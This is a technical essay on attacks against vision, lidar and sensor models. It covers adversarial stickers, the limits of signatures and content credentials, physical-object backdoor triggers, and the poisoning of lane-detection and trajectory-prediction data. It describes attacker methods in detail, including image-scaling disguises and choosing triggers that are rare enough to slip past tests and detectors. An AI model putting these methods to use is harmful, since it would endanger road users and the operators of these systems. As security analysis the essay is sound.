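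None of these controls has malfunctioned. The provenance record may later help investigators by showing which car photographed the sign and when. The agencies recommend keeping such records in a signed ledger that allows new entries but no changes to existing ones.

In trusted computing, a secure enclave, which is an isolated part of a processor, can ensure that the computer applies the right *f* and *θ* to the right *x*. If the model's output *f*(*x*; *θ*) is an incorrect "speed limit", the enclave protects that answer as well as it would protect a correct one.

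Most of the remaining recommendations concern storage, privacy and deletion. The exception is ongoing risk assessment, which could identify altered signs as a danger if the assessors look beyond the data. The guidance also lists adversarial testing before deployment and monitoring for anomalous behaviour afterwards. Either could cover physical attacks, but the agencies don't explain how.

### Adversarial examples and data cleaning

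The guidance mentions adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model err, but it describes them as something malicious actors introduce "into datasets". That wording fits an attacker who corrupts a test set or a training set (the latter is poisoning), but it fits evasion poorly, because the stickers work on a passing car whether or not anyone stores the picture.

The recommended remedies have the same limitation. Under this heading the agencies list anomaly detection, data sanitisation, secure training pipelines, anonymisation and ensembles, which combine the outputs of several models. Only ensembles could affect how a car in service interprets a frame. The agencies recommend them against poisoning because malicious inputs may affect only some of the models. In a car, every model would receive the same picture of the altered sign, and an attack computed on one model often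 works on others. An ensemble might still help, but the guidance includes no measurements.

Cleaning the training data could even be counterproductive. If developers receive a recording of the altered sign and a person labels it "stop sign", the recording is useful for training because it shows a sign the current model can't recognize. A filter that discards statistically unusual images might remove it.

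### Testing the drift rule on one sign

The agencies' rule is that slow changes suggest drift and abrupt changes suggest an attack. This rule is hard to apply to a brief, local deception.

Suppose a fleet passes 250 stop signs a total of 10,000 times a day, or 40 times each, and its detector misses the sign on 2% of passes, or 200 times on a normal day. Somebody then covers one sign for an hour with a pattern that fools the detector, and six more vehicles miss it.

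The fleet's accuracy falls from 98% to 97.94%. If misses are independent, their daily number has a standard deviation of

√(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14

so an extra six are lost in ordinary variation. The attack was abrupt at the sign, but in the fleet's statistics there is no abrupt change to notice.

Counting misses separately for each sign works much better. A sign with 40 passes a day has 0.8 misses on average, and chance alone would produce six or more about once in 7,300 days. Across all 250 signs, an alarm set at six misses would sound falsely about once a month, which an operator could probably tolerate. False alarms would be more frequent in practice because errors cluster, as when low sun or a parked lorry hides a sign from several vehicles in a row. Even a perfect alarm would sound only after some vehicles had driven past the sign.

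A more basic difficulty is that a detector doesn't record the signs it misses. The operator has to know from a map or from other journeys that a sign was there.

The rule can also fail in the opposite direction. The guidance's first example of drift is a change of units from miles to kilometres somewhere in the data pipeline, which would be innocent but sudden. A patient attacker, meanwhile, could make changes slowly. The agencies present the rule as a matter of likelihood, and it is a reasonable first guess about a whole system, but it is a poor way to rule out an attack limited to one place and one hour.

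### What a signature proves

Of all these controls, digital signatures give the strongest guarantee, so it is worth setting out exactly what they guarantee. The camera computes a hash *H*(*x*) of the frame and signs it with a private key that nobody else has. The receiver uses the matching public key to check the signature *σ* against the frame that arrived:

*σ* = Sign(*H*(*x*))

Verify(*x*, *σ*) = accept

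If anyone changes even one pixel in transit, the hash changes and the check fails. An attacker without the private key cannot feasibly forge a signature for the altered frame.

Now let the attacker change the scene from *w* to *w*′ by adding stickers. The camera does what it always does:

*x*′ = *S*(*w*′)

*σ*′ = Sign(*H*(*x*′))

Verify(*x*′, *σ*′) = accept

The receiver works only with *x*′ and *σ*′, so it cannot compare *w*′ with the original scene *w*. A valid signature correctly shows that *x*′ is what the camera recorded, but not whether *f*(*x*′; *θ*) gives the sign its correct meaning.

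Signing data earlier doesn't protect against stickers. *On-Device Watermarking* (2025) proposes a signing chip directly after the converter, with a unique key for each device. A digital signature can't be applied any earlier, because the converter produces the numbers to be signed. The chip addresses a problem that *Signing Right Away* (2025) describes as "garbage in, gospel out". Software that signs pixels later can attest only that it received them, so it also signs a false video stream that an intruder feeds into the hardware. A chip at the converter prevents this, but it still signs images of a manipulated scene, because the scene, the lens and the light-sensitive cells all come before it. Similarly, a lidar that accepts an attacker's laser pulses signs the resulting point cloud.

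### Content credentials and a photographed screen

The agencies also recommend content credentials, which are signed metadata recording who or what made a file and how it was edited. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The agencies warn that this metadata alone doesn't show whether the content is "true".

Supporters and critics of the C2PA standard largely agree that it does not establish whether content is true. In *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a Microsoft report, Young, Vaughan and colleagues write that validated provenance does not prove truth, and that trust in the content depends on trust in the signer. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critique, finds only two security claims in the C2PA specifications. Software that follows them can detect tampering with the credentials and changes to certain bits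 of the file, but not to bits in an "exclusion range". According to *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026), a valid signature links unmodified metadata to a particular key but does not certify that the assertions are true.

Trust in the signer is a sensible test for a news photograph, where a person might lie about the time or place. It is much less useful for a road camera, because the signer is a device that works correctly and the frame can still mislead the model.

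In *Solutions to Deepfakes*, Vilesov, Tian and colleagues (2024) photographed a synthetic image with ProofMode, a phone app that implements the C2PA standard, and the resulting picture passed verification. They used the app in place of a camera with built-in signing and show only one example, but the reasoning applies to any signing camera, because somebody did take the photograph and nobody changed it afterwards.

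Suppose a real scene *w*₁ and a screen *w*₂ produce exactly the same frame. Then any check *g* that uses only the frame must give the same answer for both:

*S*(*w*₁) = *S*(*w*₂), so *g*(*S*(*w*₁)) = *g*(*S*(*w*₂))

A screen may leave faint traces in an image, such as the wavy moiré pattern that appears when its pixels and the camera's don't line up. Vilesov and colleagues still consider detection from a single image difficult, so they look to additional measurements. Two cameras can check whether everything in view lies in one plane, although an elaborate display that showed each camera a different image could defeat them. Lidar or polarisation sensors would be harder to deceive but would cost more. Because paintings and documents are also flat, Vilesov and colleagues suggest labelling each picture as a flat or three-dimensional scene and letting the viewer judge.

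Such a label could reveal that a pedestrian is only an image on a roadside screen, but it would do little to detect the altered stop sign, which is flat with or without stickers. The stickers are visible in the frame, however, so a better model could in principle read the sign correctly from the same numbers. No model could use those numbers to identify a screen that produced a perfect copy of a real scene.

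A fault in a Nikon camera, by contrast, led to an ordinary security failure. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that Adam Horshack made an AI-generated image of a pug flying a plane, put it into a file in Nikon's own format, and exploited a flaw in the camera's multiple exposure mode to get it signed. The camera signed an exact digital copy of the image, not a photograph of a screen, so the signature certified a capture that had never taken place.

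Nikon responded to that vulnerability by pausing the service to work on a fix and announcing that it would revoke all the certificates it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. Young and colleagues argue that trustworthy signing in a camera requires secure hardware enclaves, which would make this kind of substitution harder. Revoking certificates would not address a camera that correctly signs its own photograph of a screen, because the certificate is not faulty.

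### Masks and false video feeds

Biometric security has separate names and standards for these two problems. In a presentation attack, which changes *w*, a person shows the camera something deceptive, such as a mask. In an injection attack, which changes *x*, the attacker replaces the video on its way from the camera to the recognition software.

ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), the first part of the ISO/IEC 30107 series, covers only attacks at the capture device while it is collecting the face, fingerprint or other characteristic. In November 2024, the European standards body CEN published a specification for injection attacks, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (CEN/TS 18099), which defines them as replacing the user's original sample with another before the software extracts features. An international counterpart with the same title, ISO/IEC 25456, is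 still a working draft. ISO and IEC plan to publish it in 2027, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026).

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which set rules for services that verify people's identity, also have separate requirements for the two attacks.

| | Presentation attack | Injection attack |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric example | A mask in front of the camera | A false video feed |
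| Road equivalent | Stickers on a stop sign | Recorded frames played into the camera's data link |
| Standard | ISO/IEC 30107 | CEN/TS 18099; ISO/IEC 25456 in preparation |
| NIST requirement for remote checks | Tests must show that the system accepts fewer than 7% of impostor attacks | Services must check for a genuine sensor, use authenticated channels and analyse the media for forgery |

NIST points out that detecting presentation attacks also gives some protection against injection, because a false feed then has to look like a live person too. But even perfect camera authentication doesn't protect against presentation attacks, because it doesn't show whether the face in front of the camera is a mask.

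The 7% limit also shows how different the two kinds of assurance are. Forging a signature without the key is practically impossible, but a mask detector has a measured error rate, and that rate holds only for masks like those in the test. If every attempt had an independent 7% chance of success, an attacker allowed ten attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 52%

Real services can limit the number of attempts. They can also interact with the person. When a staff member attends a remote check, NIST requires random cues, such as a request to move an object between the camera and the face. A car can't use this kind of check on a stop sign because the sign can't respond.

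Cryptography is the right tool against injection, but even there protection is incomplete. Experts quoted in Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* think cameras could cryptographically prove that their built-in software is genuine, but they don't expect this to become mandatory soon. Many webcams and embedded sensors remain unprotected.

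### What the controls do stop

Data-security controls are effective against attacks on data, provided that the operator sets them up for the attack in question. Replay is a good example. A signature alone doesn't prevent it, because last night's footage of a quiet fence still carries last night's valid signatures. The camera also has to sign a frame number *i* and a time *t*:

*σ* = Sign(*H*(*x*, *i*, *t*))

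The receiver can then reject any frame whose number it has already received or whose timestamp is too old. An intruder who replays the footage must either keep the old number and timestamp, which the receiver will notice, or change them, which invalidates the signature. The receiver can also detect missing frames from gaps in the numbering.

Replacing a signed image is easier to stop than manipulating the scene, because the new pixels don't match the old signature. Signatures also protect model weights from alteration. A car that checks a model file's signature before loading it will reject an altered copy, but it will accept a model that already had a backdoor when the manufacturer signed it.

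Hashes help against poisoning through expired web domains. The agencies recommend that dataset compilers publish a hash of every item and that users discard downloads that don't match. If an attacker buys an expired domain and serves a different image, users who check the hash will discard it. But an image that was already malicious when the compiler hashed it will pass the check.

Access control and encryption also help indirectly against physical attacks. If they keep the model's weights and training data secret, the attacker lacks white-box knowledge and has a harder time computing an effective pattern.

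### How much secrecy is worth

An attacker without the model's weights can still design a pattern on a substitute model and hope that it transfers to the real one. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reviews 40 papers and describes strong transfer to commercial and confidential systems as an unsolved challenge for attackers, so keeping the weights secret does offer some protection.

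Rough estimates from Wang, Xie and colleagues' work on traffic signs suggest that secrecy would prevent only about a quarter of the successful attacks with their best phantom sign. Transferred hiding attacks succeeded far less often, in 12.6% of encounters.

A low rate per encounter may not be reassuring at a busy junction either. If each passing car had an independent 12.6% chance of missing the sign, the chance that at least one of ten cars would miss it would be 1 − 0.874¹⁰, or about 74%. Cars running the same model in the same light would tend to fail or succeed together, so the real figure could be well below 74%.

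Secrecy also gives little protection if the attacker can test patterns on the real system, as Burbano and colleagues did with GPT-4o. The operator of a guarded site can restrict who sends images to its model, but a car manufacturer has much less control because anyone can buy the car and drive it past a printed sign as often as they like.

Attacks on the sensor itself may not depend on the model's weights at all. The researchers who removed a pedestrian from a lidar's point cloud could have done so without access to any model files.

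## Attacks that combine poisoned training with the physical world

An attacker can combine poisoning with a physical attack by planting a backdoor during training and later triggering it with a real object placed in front of a working sensor. An attacker can also stage a scene in front of working sensors to poison the training data made from their recordings. Researchers have several times demonstrated backdoors triggered by real objects, but poisoning through staged scenes is still largely conjecture.

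### Ordinary objects as triggers

Eykholt and colleagues had to compute their stickers because the sign classifiers they attacked were sound. With a backdoor, the attacker fits the model to the object instead, so the object can be as ordinary as a traffic cone. Write *w* + *o* for a scene *w* with the object *o* in it, and *y*\* for the wrong answer the attacker wants:

In training: *P* contains examples (*S*(*w* + *o*), *y*\*)

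In use: *f*(*S*(*w*′ + *o*); *θ*(*P*)) = *y*\* in a new scene *w*′

Months may pass between the two steps, and different people can carry them out. Whoever places the object needs no access to a computer and only has to know which object to use.

A physical trigger will look different in a new scene. Most early backdoor attacks used a trigger with the same appearance and position in every image, and *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2021) showed that such attacks become far less effective when the trigger's appearance or position changes. As in expectation over transformation, an attacker can make poisoned examples that show the object from many angles and in different light, so that the model learns to respond to all of these views. Developers may accidentally help the attacker, since they often rotate and shift their training images to add variety.

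In *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) used a trigger with no fixed shape, so that various patches of mud on the road or lens could activate the backdoor. They report an average gain in success rate of 25.15% over other methods. But mud may also activate the backdoor by chance, which makes it easier to discover before the attacker wants to use it.

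The object also has to affect whatever the sensor measures. *Physical Backdoor*, by Yin, Lou and colleagues, uses a temperature-based trigger for thermal cameras. *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* (Salmi and Bogucka, 2026) uses distortion from radio hardware to attack a model that classifies radio signals.

### Sunglasses, tattoos and earrings

*Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (Wenger, Passanati and colleagues, 2020) was the most thorough early test of everyday objects as triggers, and it used seven of them against face recognition. The team photographed ten volunteers indoors and outdoors, collecting 535 pictures without a trigger and 2,670 with one. They then adapted three existing face recognition networks to the ten people. A quarter of the training pictures showed the trigger, and these were all labelled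 as one chosen person.

The table gives the share of new trigger photographs that each network assigned to that person. The figures in brackets are each network's accuracy on clean photographs. Without a backdoor, that accuracy was 99% to 100%.

| Trigger | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dots | 100% (98%) | 96% (90%) | 98% (90%) |
| Sunglasses | 100% (100%) | 94% (99%) | 100% (100%) |
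| Tattoo, outline | 99% (99%) | 95% (92%) | 99% (90%) |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% (99%) | 95% (93%) | 99% (90%) |
| White tape | 98% (98%) | 81% (94%) | 95% (97%) |
| Bandana | 98% (100%) | 98% (94%) | 99% (100%) |
| Earrings | 69% (92%) | 85% (63%) | 58% (89%) |

Wenger and colleagues summarise their results as over 90% success for every trigger except earrings, with negligible loss of accuracy. That is true of VGG16, but white tape reached only 81% on DenseNet, and several of the other models lost up to ten percentage points of clean accuracy. A developer who expected 99% accuracy and got 90% would probably investigate.

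Earrings failed because people wear them at the edge of the face, while the networks relied mainly on features near its centre. When the researchers digitally moved the earrings onto the face, the attack succeeded 99% of the time. Moving sunglasses and bandanas off the face reduced their success rates to 81% and 72%. An attacker therefore has to choose an object that sits on the part of the face the model already relies on.

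The main reason for caution is the high poison rate the attack requires. Wenger and colleagues conclude that an attacker needs to control 15% to 25% of the training data, far more than anyone could buy through expired web domains. They also tested a weaker attacker who supplied pictures for only 10 of 75 people and poisoned a quarter of those pictures. Four of the six remaining triggers still succeeded at least 97% of the time, while dots fell to 85% and tape to 68%.

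The attacker may not need to photograph anybody for the training set. In another test, the researchers pasted sunglasses and bandanas into clean pictures, and real ones later activated the backdoor about as well as pasted ones did. All these rates are per photograph, and the test pictures show the same ten volunteers, so the rates don't show how often an attacker would fool a camera at a door.

### Traffic cones on the road

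A lane detector outputs lines instead of a class, so an attacker can't just replace one label with another. In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022), Han, Yang and colleagues redrew the lane lines in the training data to point the wrong way whenever two traffic cones appeared in a particular arrangement. They chose an arrangement they had not found in common traffic datasets, because ordinary roadworks would otherwise set off the backdoor.

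Han and colleagues assume that the attacker works for a company that labels training images, a service that developers of automated vehicles commonly buy. The attacker doesn't know which kind of model the customer will train. They poisoned 20 to 100 of 3,626 training images, or 0.6% to 2.8%, and trained four lane detectors on them. They measured the angle between the correct direction of travel and the one implied by the detected lanes, using 50 clean test images and the same 50 with cones added.

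On clean images, the average error was no more than 2.8 degrees for any model, almost the same as for models trained without poison. With the cones, it ranged from 18.5 to 25.7 degrees, averaged over the different amounts of poison. Twenty poisoned images were enough to produce errors of 15.8 to 24.6 degrees. The paper's introduction gives a success rate of about 96%, but the angles are more informative because they show how far the detected lanes moved.

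Anyone who looks at a poisoned image can see that its lines are wrong. Han and colleagues therefore devised a second version that exploits image scaling. Developers shrink pictures before training, and simple scaling methods ignore many of the original pixels. If a picture shrinks by a factor of four in each direction, every new pixel replaces 16 old ones, but the software may calculate it from only four of those. An attacker who changes mainly the pixels that count can make a picture that looks normal at full size and turns into a different one when shrunk. In symbols, the attacker starts with a clean picture *s* and looks for an altered picture *s*\* that minimises

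‖*s*\* − *s*‖ + ‖scale(*s*\*) − *s*ₒ‖

where *s*ₒ is a small picture with the cones and a bend in the opposite direction. An inspector who opens *s*\* sees a road without cones and correct lane lines. The model trains on *s*ₒ with the lines for *s*. With this version, the cones caused average errors of 21.3 to 34.9 degrees.

Han and colleagues also placed real cones in front of two vehicles, in a parking area and on a road. In one run, a small unmanned vehicle mistook a right turn for a left one and hit roadside trees. The researchers present these runs as examples and give no success rate, so the tests show that real cones can activate the backdoor, but not how reliably.

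### An object on a metal plate

Structural health monitoring uses sensors attached to bridges, rails or industrial equipment to find damage early. In June 2026, the French research institute CEA-List announced a backdoor attack on such a system. *SHM* describes a metal plate fitted with piezoelectric sensors, which convert vibrations into voltages, and a neural network that estimates the position and size of a defect from their signals. When an object was placed on the plate as a trigger, the poisoned model missed real defects in more than 80% of cases. A purely digital trigger worked in more than 90%. The model behaved as usual on normal data.

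*Deceiving Defect Detection*, the team's slides from a Paris workshop in September 2025, explains why the physical version was harder. A digital trigger changes some numbers in the data and leaves the rest alone, whereas a real object changes how waves travel through the plate. For a defect *d* and an object *o*, the measurement can be written as

*S*(*d*, *o*) = *S*₀ + *A*(*d*) + *B*(*o*) + *I*(*d*, *o*)

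*S*₀ is the signal from the bare plate, *A* the effect of the defect alone and *B* the effect of the object alone. *I* is the remainder, which arises because waves disturbed by the defect also reach the object, and vice versa. *I* changes whenever the defect or the object moves, so the model can't learn the trigger as a fixed pattern.

This interaction also disturbed the model's estimates of where defects were. The team responded by changing the loss. Let *p* be a defect's true position and *ρ* its true radius, with *p̂* and *ρ̂* the model's estimates and *β* and *γ* adjustable weights. Training then minimised

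average over clean data of [ ‖*p* − *p̂*‖² + *β*(*ρ* − *ρ̂*)² ] + *γ* · average over poisoned data of [ *β* *ρ̂*² ]

The second average contains only the estimated radius, because every poisoned example is falsely labeled with a radius of zero. Errors in position are not penalized when the object is present.

An attacker who only supplies data can't do this, because the developer chooses the loss. The slides also list equal numbers of poisoned and clean examples, with 1,810 simulated and 272 measured in each set. So the attacker in the 2025 version is much more like the hostile trainer in BadNets than like a dishonest labelling company.

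The physical trigger also worked less well than the digital ones. An attack counted as successful if the defect's estimated radius fell below 1 mm, too small for the system to call for a repair. The physical trigger achieved this in only 51.8% of estimates, compared with 85.7% to 98.2% for the digital ones. It worked when the object and the defect were both far enough from the ring of sensors, but failed when one masked the other. The team had suggested improving the attack with a better training method and more careful placement of the object. CEA-List didn't explain in its announcement what raised the rate to 80%.

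The 1 mm threshold makes any such rate hard to interpret without a baseline. Even the clean model misjudged the radius by 1.51 mm on average, so it may put some small defects below the threshold without an attack. The poisoned model's average error on clean data was apparently 2.06 mm. That is an increase of about a third, which the team calls a slight degradation, but an engineer comparing the two models might notice it.

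CEA-List calls the work the first experimental demonstration of its kind worldwide. Earlier research on industrial monitoring had mostly put triggers into the data. In *Physics-Constrained Backdoor Attacks on Power System Fault Localization* (2022), for example, altering one measurement made a model assign most faults in a power grid to a single location out of 86. *An Illumination Based Backdoor Attack Against Crack Detection Systems* is closer because it uses lighting to attack the inspection of laser welds, but those welds are on a production line, not in a structure in service. CEA-List said in June that the team planned to submit a paper to a leading conference. None appears to have been published by early October 2026, so the only source for the 80% figure is still an announcement.

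### Staged scenes that become training data

If an operator retrains a model on recordings from service, an attacker could stage a scene *w*′ in front of a working sensor and wait for the recording to enter the next training set:

*x* = *S*(*w*′)

*D*₁ = *D*₀ ∪ {(*x*, *y*)}

*θ*₁ = *T*(*D*₁)

*D*₀ is the old training set, and *θ*₁ denotes the new model's weights. The attacker controls only the scene. The operator's equipment produces *x*, and the operator decides whether to keep it and which label *y* to attach.

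The label is the attacker's main obstacle. If a person labels the recording correctly, the example may do no harm or may even make the model more robust. Staging is more likely to work where no person checks the label. Some operators may let the deployed model label new recordings, and a sticker that fools that model could then put wrong labels into the next model's training data. The NIST example of imitated faults in industrial control data works in a similar way.

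Trajectory prediction, which forecasts where other vehicles will go over the next few seconds, may be the clearest case. Each training example pairs a vehicle's recent path with the path it took next, which serves as the label. Someone who drives unusually near a recording vehicle and then swerves towards it creates an example whose data and label are both genuine.

*Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction* (Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli, 2023) reports the closest experiment to a combined attack. As the trigger, the researchers changed a nearby vehicle's recorded path into a rare but drivable one. They then gave that vehicle a harmful future path, such as a turn towards the automated vehicle, and bent the lanes on the stored map until the new path looked like normal driving. They altered 5% of the examples in Argoverse, a public driving dataset,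 and trained models whose design the attacker didn't know.

An attack counted as successful if the forecast error was more than 1 metre larger than the clean model's. The table shows average forecast errors and, for each model, the result with the substitute model that gave the highest success rate.

| Model | Error without poison | Poisoned model, no trigger | Poisoned model, with trigger | Attack success |
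|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiVT | 0.66 m | 0.75 m | 3.67 m | 91.1% |
| TNT | 0.95 m | 1.14 m | 3.61 m | 90.7% |
| LaneGCN | 0.71 m | 1.12 m | 2.92 m | 89.2% |
| MMTransformer | 0.70 m | 1.49 m | 3.05 m | 80.0% |

Pourkeshavarz and colleagues call the attack unnoticeable, which is fair for HiVT. However, MMTransformer's ordinary error more than doubled, and a developer who compared the model with its previous version would almost certainly notice. A defence that limits unusually large training updates and adds noise to them reduced the attack's success rate by only 2.6 points for HiVT and 4.6 for MMTransformer.

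The experiment took place entirely in data files. A driver could follow the unusual path but couldn't bend the road to make it look natural, so they would have to find one with a suitable bend. The attacker in the experiment also picked the recordings that would influence training most. Choosing them at random lowered the success rate against LaneGCN from 89.2% to 70.7%, and an attacker in real traffic has even less choice.

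The driving required is feasible for a dataset of this size. Argoverse has about 206,000 training sequences of five seconds each, so poisoning 5% of them takes 10,300 sequences, or about 14 hours of driving. That assumes the operator records every manoeuvre and keeps all of them for training. A large fleet collects far more data, so 14 hours would have little effect if the share of poisoned data matters more than the amount. No result settles whether share or amount matters more for trajectory prediction. *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors* (2023) also studies poisoning of these models.

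More recent work extends the idea to robots that learn continuously. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks on world models, which predict the results of a machine's actions. It describes five phases in a backdoor's life. In the last, "reinforcement", the machine stores the result of a successful attack as legitimate experience and later learns from it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *Towards Safe World Models* that errors in observations can persist through updates, with or without an attacker. Both works organise existing research and don't test the full route from a staged scene to a retrained model. Such a test would have to follow a system through at least one round of retraining, and Khan and colleagues list short-term evaluation among the main gaps in research on vehicle perception.

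### Which checks catch which half

Security checks can catch some versions of these attacks during data collection, depending on how the trigger got into the training set.

| Check | Trigger pasted into a picture | Real photograph with a false label | Staged scene with a true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera signature | Detects the edit | Accepts the picture | Accepts the picture |
| Record of who supplied the label | Identifies the supplier | Identifies the supplier | Finds nothing false |
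| Inspection of pictures and labels | May find it | May find it | Unlikely to find it |
| Test on clean inputs | Usually misses the backdoor | Usually misses the backdoor | Usually misses the backdoor |

A signature made inside the camera would help against Han and colleagues' attack, because both versions of the attack alter pictures after capture. It wouldn't help against real photographs of volunteers in sunglasses. When a scene is staged, provenance does harm, because a complete and truthful record makes the recording look more trustworthy.

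Inspection works best when people examine what the model actually receives. Han and colleagues note that a person could spot their image-scaling attack by looking at the shrunken pictures, but that developers usually shrink pictures and train on them in one automatic process. Saving a sample of the shrunken pictures for inspection would be an easy precaution.

Automatic checks have performed poorly when the trigger is a real object. Wenger and colleagues tried Spectral Signatures, which looks for statistical outliers in a model's internal responses to its training data. It found 41% to 45% of the poisoned pictures, and retraining without them lowered the attack's success by less than 2%. Neural Cleanse, which examines the finished model for a small change that pushes every input into the same class, detected 60% of the models with a dot trigger but none of those with a tattoo or bandana.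 The poisoned examples probably don't stand out because networks respond to real objects much as they do to ordinary parts of a picture.

The CEA-List team adapted Neural Cleanse to models that estimate quantities. They found digital triggers relatively easy to detect, but only under strong assumptions. They didn't report the same result when the trigger was an object on the plate.

Accuracy tests miss a backdoor because the trigger is rare. If it occurs by chance in one ordinary scene out of 100,000, a test set of 10,000 scenes contains no example with a probability of

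(1 − 0.00001)¹⁰’⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 90%

Even if a single error did occur, it would lower the measured accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. In *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026), a backdoor triggered by an altered temperature reading succeeded 94.9% of the time on average. The backdoored model's error on clean data was 16.86, compared with 16.59 for a model trained without the backdoor, a difference well within the variation between training runs.

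An object that is too common can expose the attack during testing. Any serious test of face recognition includes people in sunglasses, so a model that identified all of them as the same person would fail. The attacker needs an object ordinary enough to avoid suspicion but rare enough to be absent from the test set, which is why Han and colleagues used two cones in an unusual arrangement instead of a single cone.

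Developers can add likely triggers to their tests, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Fifty common roadside objects form 1,225 pairs, and if each pair can be arranged in 100 noticeably different ways, a full test needs 122,500 scenes, even without varying the weather or the road.

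## Access, cost, reach and recovery compared

An operator dividing a security budget between these threats needs to know what an attacker needs to carry out each one and how much damage it can do. The table describes typical cases.

| | Physical attack | Data poisoning | Stored-data attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | A place in the sensor's view, or a line of sight to it | A way into the training data, through a supplier, a public source or a staged scene | Access to a file, link, recorder or update channel |
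| Timing | During use, with immediate effect | Before training, with an effect that may come months later | Whenever the data exist |
| Knowledge | From none at all to the model's weights | What the developer will collect and how it will be labelled | The computer system, and the model if the attacker edits its weights |
| Cost | Usually low per site, but higher for equipment that tracks a moving car | Low for public web data, probably high for private footage | Depends on how well the operator protects the computers |
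| Systems affected | Those that pass or watch the spot | All that run the resulting model | One video feed, or all that load the altered file |
| Persistence | Until the object or signal goes away | Until the developer replaces the model and cleans the data | Until the operator restores the original; theft is permanent |
| Traces left | An object on site, or only odd readings after a signal attack | Poisoned examples, if the developer kept them | Access logs, changed hashes, timing errors |
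| Chance of attribution | Fair if a camera or witness saw the person, poor for light and radio waves | Poor unless the developer recorded who supplied what | Fair if the logs survive |
| Repair | Remove the object, then fix the weakness separately | Find a clean version and remove the poison from the data | Restore an approved copy |

### Six camera-hours or 168,000

Gupta and Passerone rank evasion among the attacks that need the least capability, while poisoning generally requires privileged access to a data or model pipeline. That ranking fits an operator who trains only on private footage better than one who trains on web data, where an expired domain may be all the access an attacker needs.

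*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots and other machines that act on the world, describes how update services connect a whole fleet to shared models. A poisoned model can therefore affect many more machines than an object at one site can.

Take an invented network of 500 roadside cameras that all run the same model. One attacker places an altered object in front of a single camera for 6 hours. Another gets a backdoor into a model update, which the operator installs everywhere and leaves in place for 14 days. The exposure is

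Altered object: 1 × 6 = 6 camera-hours

Backdoored update: 500 × 14 × 24 = 168,000 camera-hours

The backdoor produces 28,000 times as much exposure, but it causes errors only when its trigger is present. If the second attacker shows the trigger to one camera for 6 hours, the model makes errors for at most 6 camera-hours, the same as with the altered object. The other 167,994 camera-hours give the attacker a choice of when and where to show the trigger. Poison that degrades the model on all inputs needs no trigger, so all 168,000 camera-hours would count, though the operator would be much more likely to notice.

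Physical attacks can also spread. Because the cameras share a model, a pattern that fools one may fool others, and 50 printed copies left out for 6 hours each would give 300 camera-hours. If differences in angle and light meant the pattern worked at only 60% of the sites, the total would fall to 180 camera-hours.

Both attackers therefore have to put an object at every site where they want an error, which makes the backdoor harder to justify than its reach suggests. Let *C*₁ be the cost of designing an effective pattern, *C*₂ the cost of planting a backdoor, *c* the cost of placing one object and *k* the number of sites. If the pattern works at a share *p* of sites and the trigger at a share *q*, the cost of each success is

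Altered object: (*C*₁ + *k* · *c*) / (*k* · *p*)

Backdoor: (*C*₂ + *k* · *c*) / (*k* · *q*)

Suppose, again with invented figures, that *C*₁ is $1,000, *C*₂ is $50,000, *c* is $50, *p* is 10% and *q* is 90%. At 10 sites, each success costs $1,500 with the altered object and about $5,600 with the backdoor. At 500 sites, the costs are $520 and about $170. They are equal at roughly 103 sites. An attacker who needs a particular camera to fail at a particular moment might still pay for the backdoor, because the altered object has only a 10% chance of working.

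### Traces and intent

A sticker is physical evidence, and the attacked camera may well have filmed the person who attached it. If the pattern fools only the software, the recording is still usable, so an investigator can watch it or run a better model on it later.

Attacks with light or radio waves leave much less evidence behind. Feng and colleagues note that an adversarial laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can cause the same perception failure. After a crash, investigators who have only the vehicle's list of detected objects probably couldn't tell an attack from an accidental failure. Raw sensor data would improve their chances if the operator had stored it.

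### What repair leaves behind

Removing the object ends a physical attack, but the model still misreads the pattern, and anyone with another copy can put it up. Fixing that weakness means changing the model or the sensors, and the attacker can respond by changing the pattern.

RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* reports that Russian forces in the war in Ukraine have painted military trucks with stripes, which experts think are meant to confuse the image recognition in Ukrainian drones. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin expects any one design to work only briefly. He told RFE/RL that developers would have to retrain the classifier on thousands of images of striped trucks, after which the Russians could change the paint and start again. Later photographs show a truck with swirls instead of stripes.

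Restoring a clean model after a poisoning attack removes the backdoor from every camera at once, provided the operator knows which version was clean. Suppose the operator releases a new model every month and discovers a backdoor in version 12. If investigators have the trigger, and the backdoor stayed in every version after it first appeared, they can use a binary search to find the last clean version in at most four tests. If the poison arrived with version 7, the operator goes back to version 6 and loses six months of improvements, possibly including fixes for known physical attacks.

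If the operator doesn't have the trigger, all 12 versions may pass the ordinary accuracy tests, and the operator has to rely on records of when suspicious data arrived. There may also be no clean version if version 1 was built from somebody else's poisoned model. Going back to an old model doesn't clean the dataset, so training on the same examples can plant the backdoor again.

An altered model file or map is usually the easiest to repair, because the operator can replace it with an approved copy. If a model is stolen, the operator can train a replacement with new weights, but patterns computed on the stolen model may still work on the replacement.

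Feng and colleagues treat recovery as a separate requirement from robustness because a machine's physical actions typically can't be undone. An operator can rerun a number plate search on stored footage, for example, but can't redo a braking decision.

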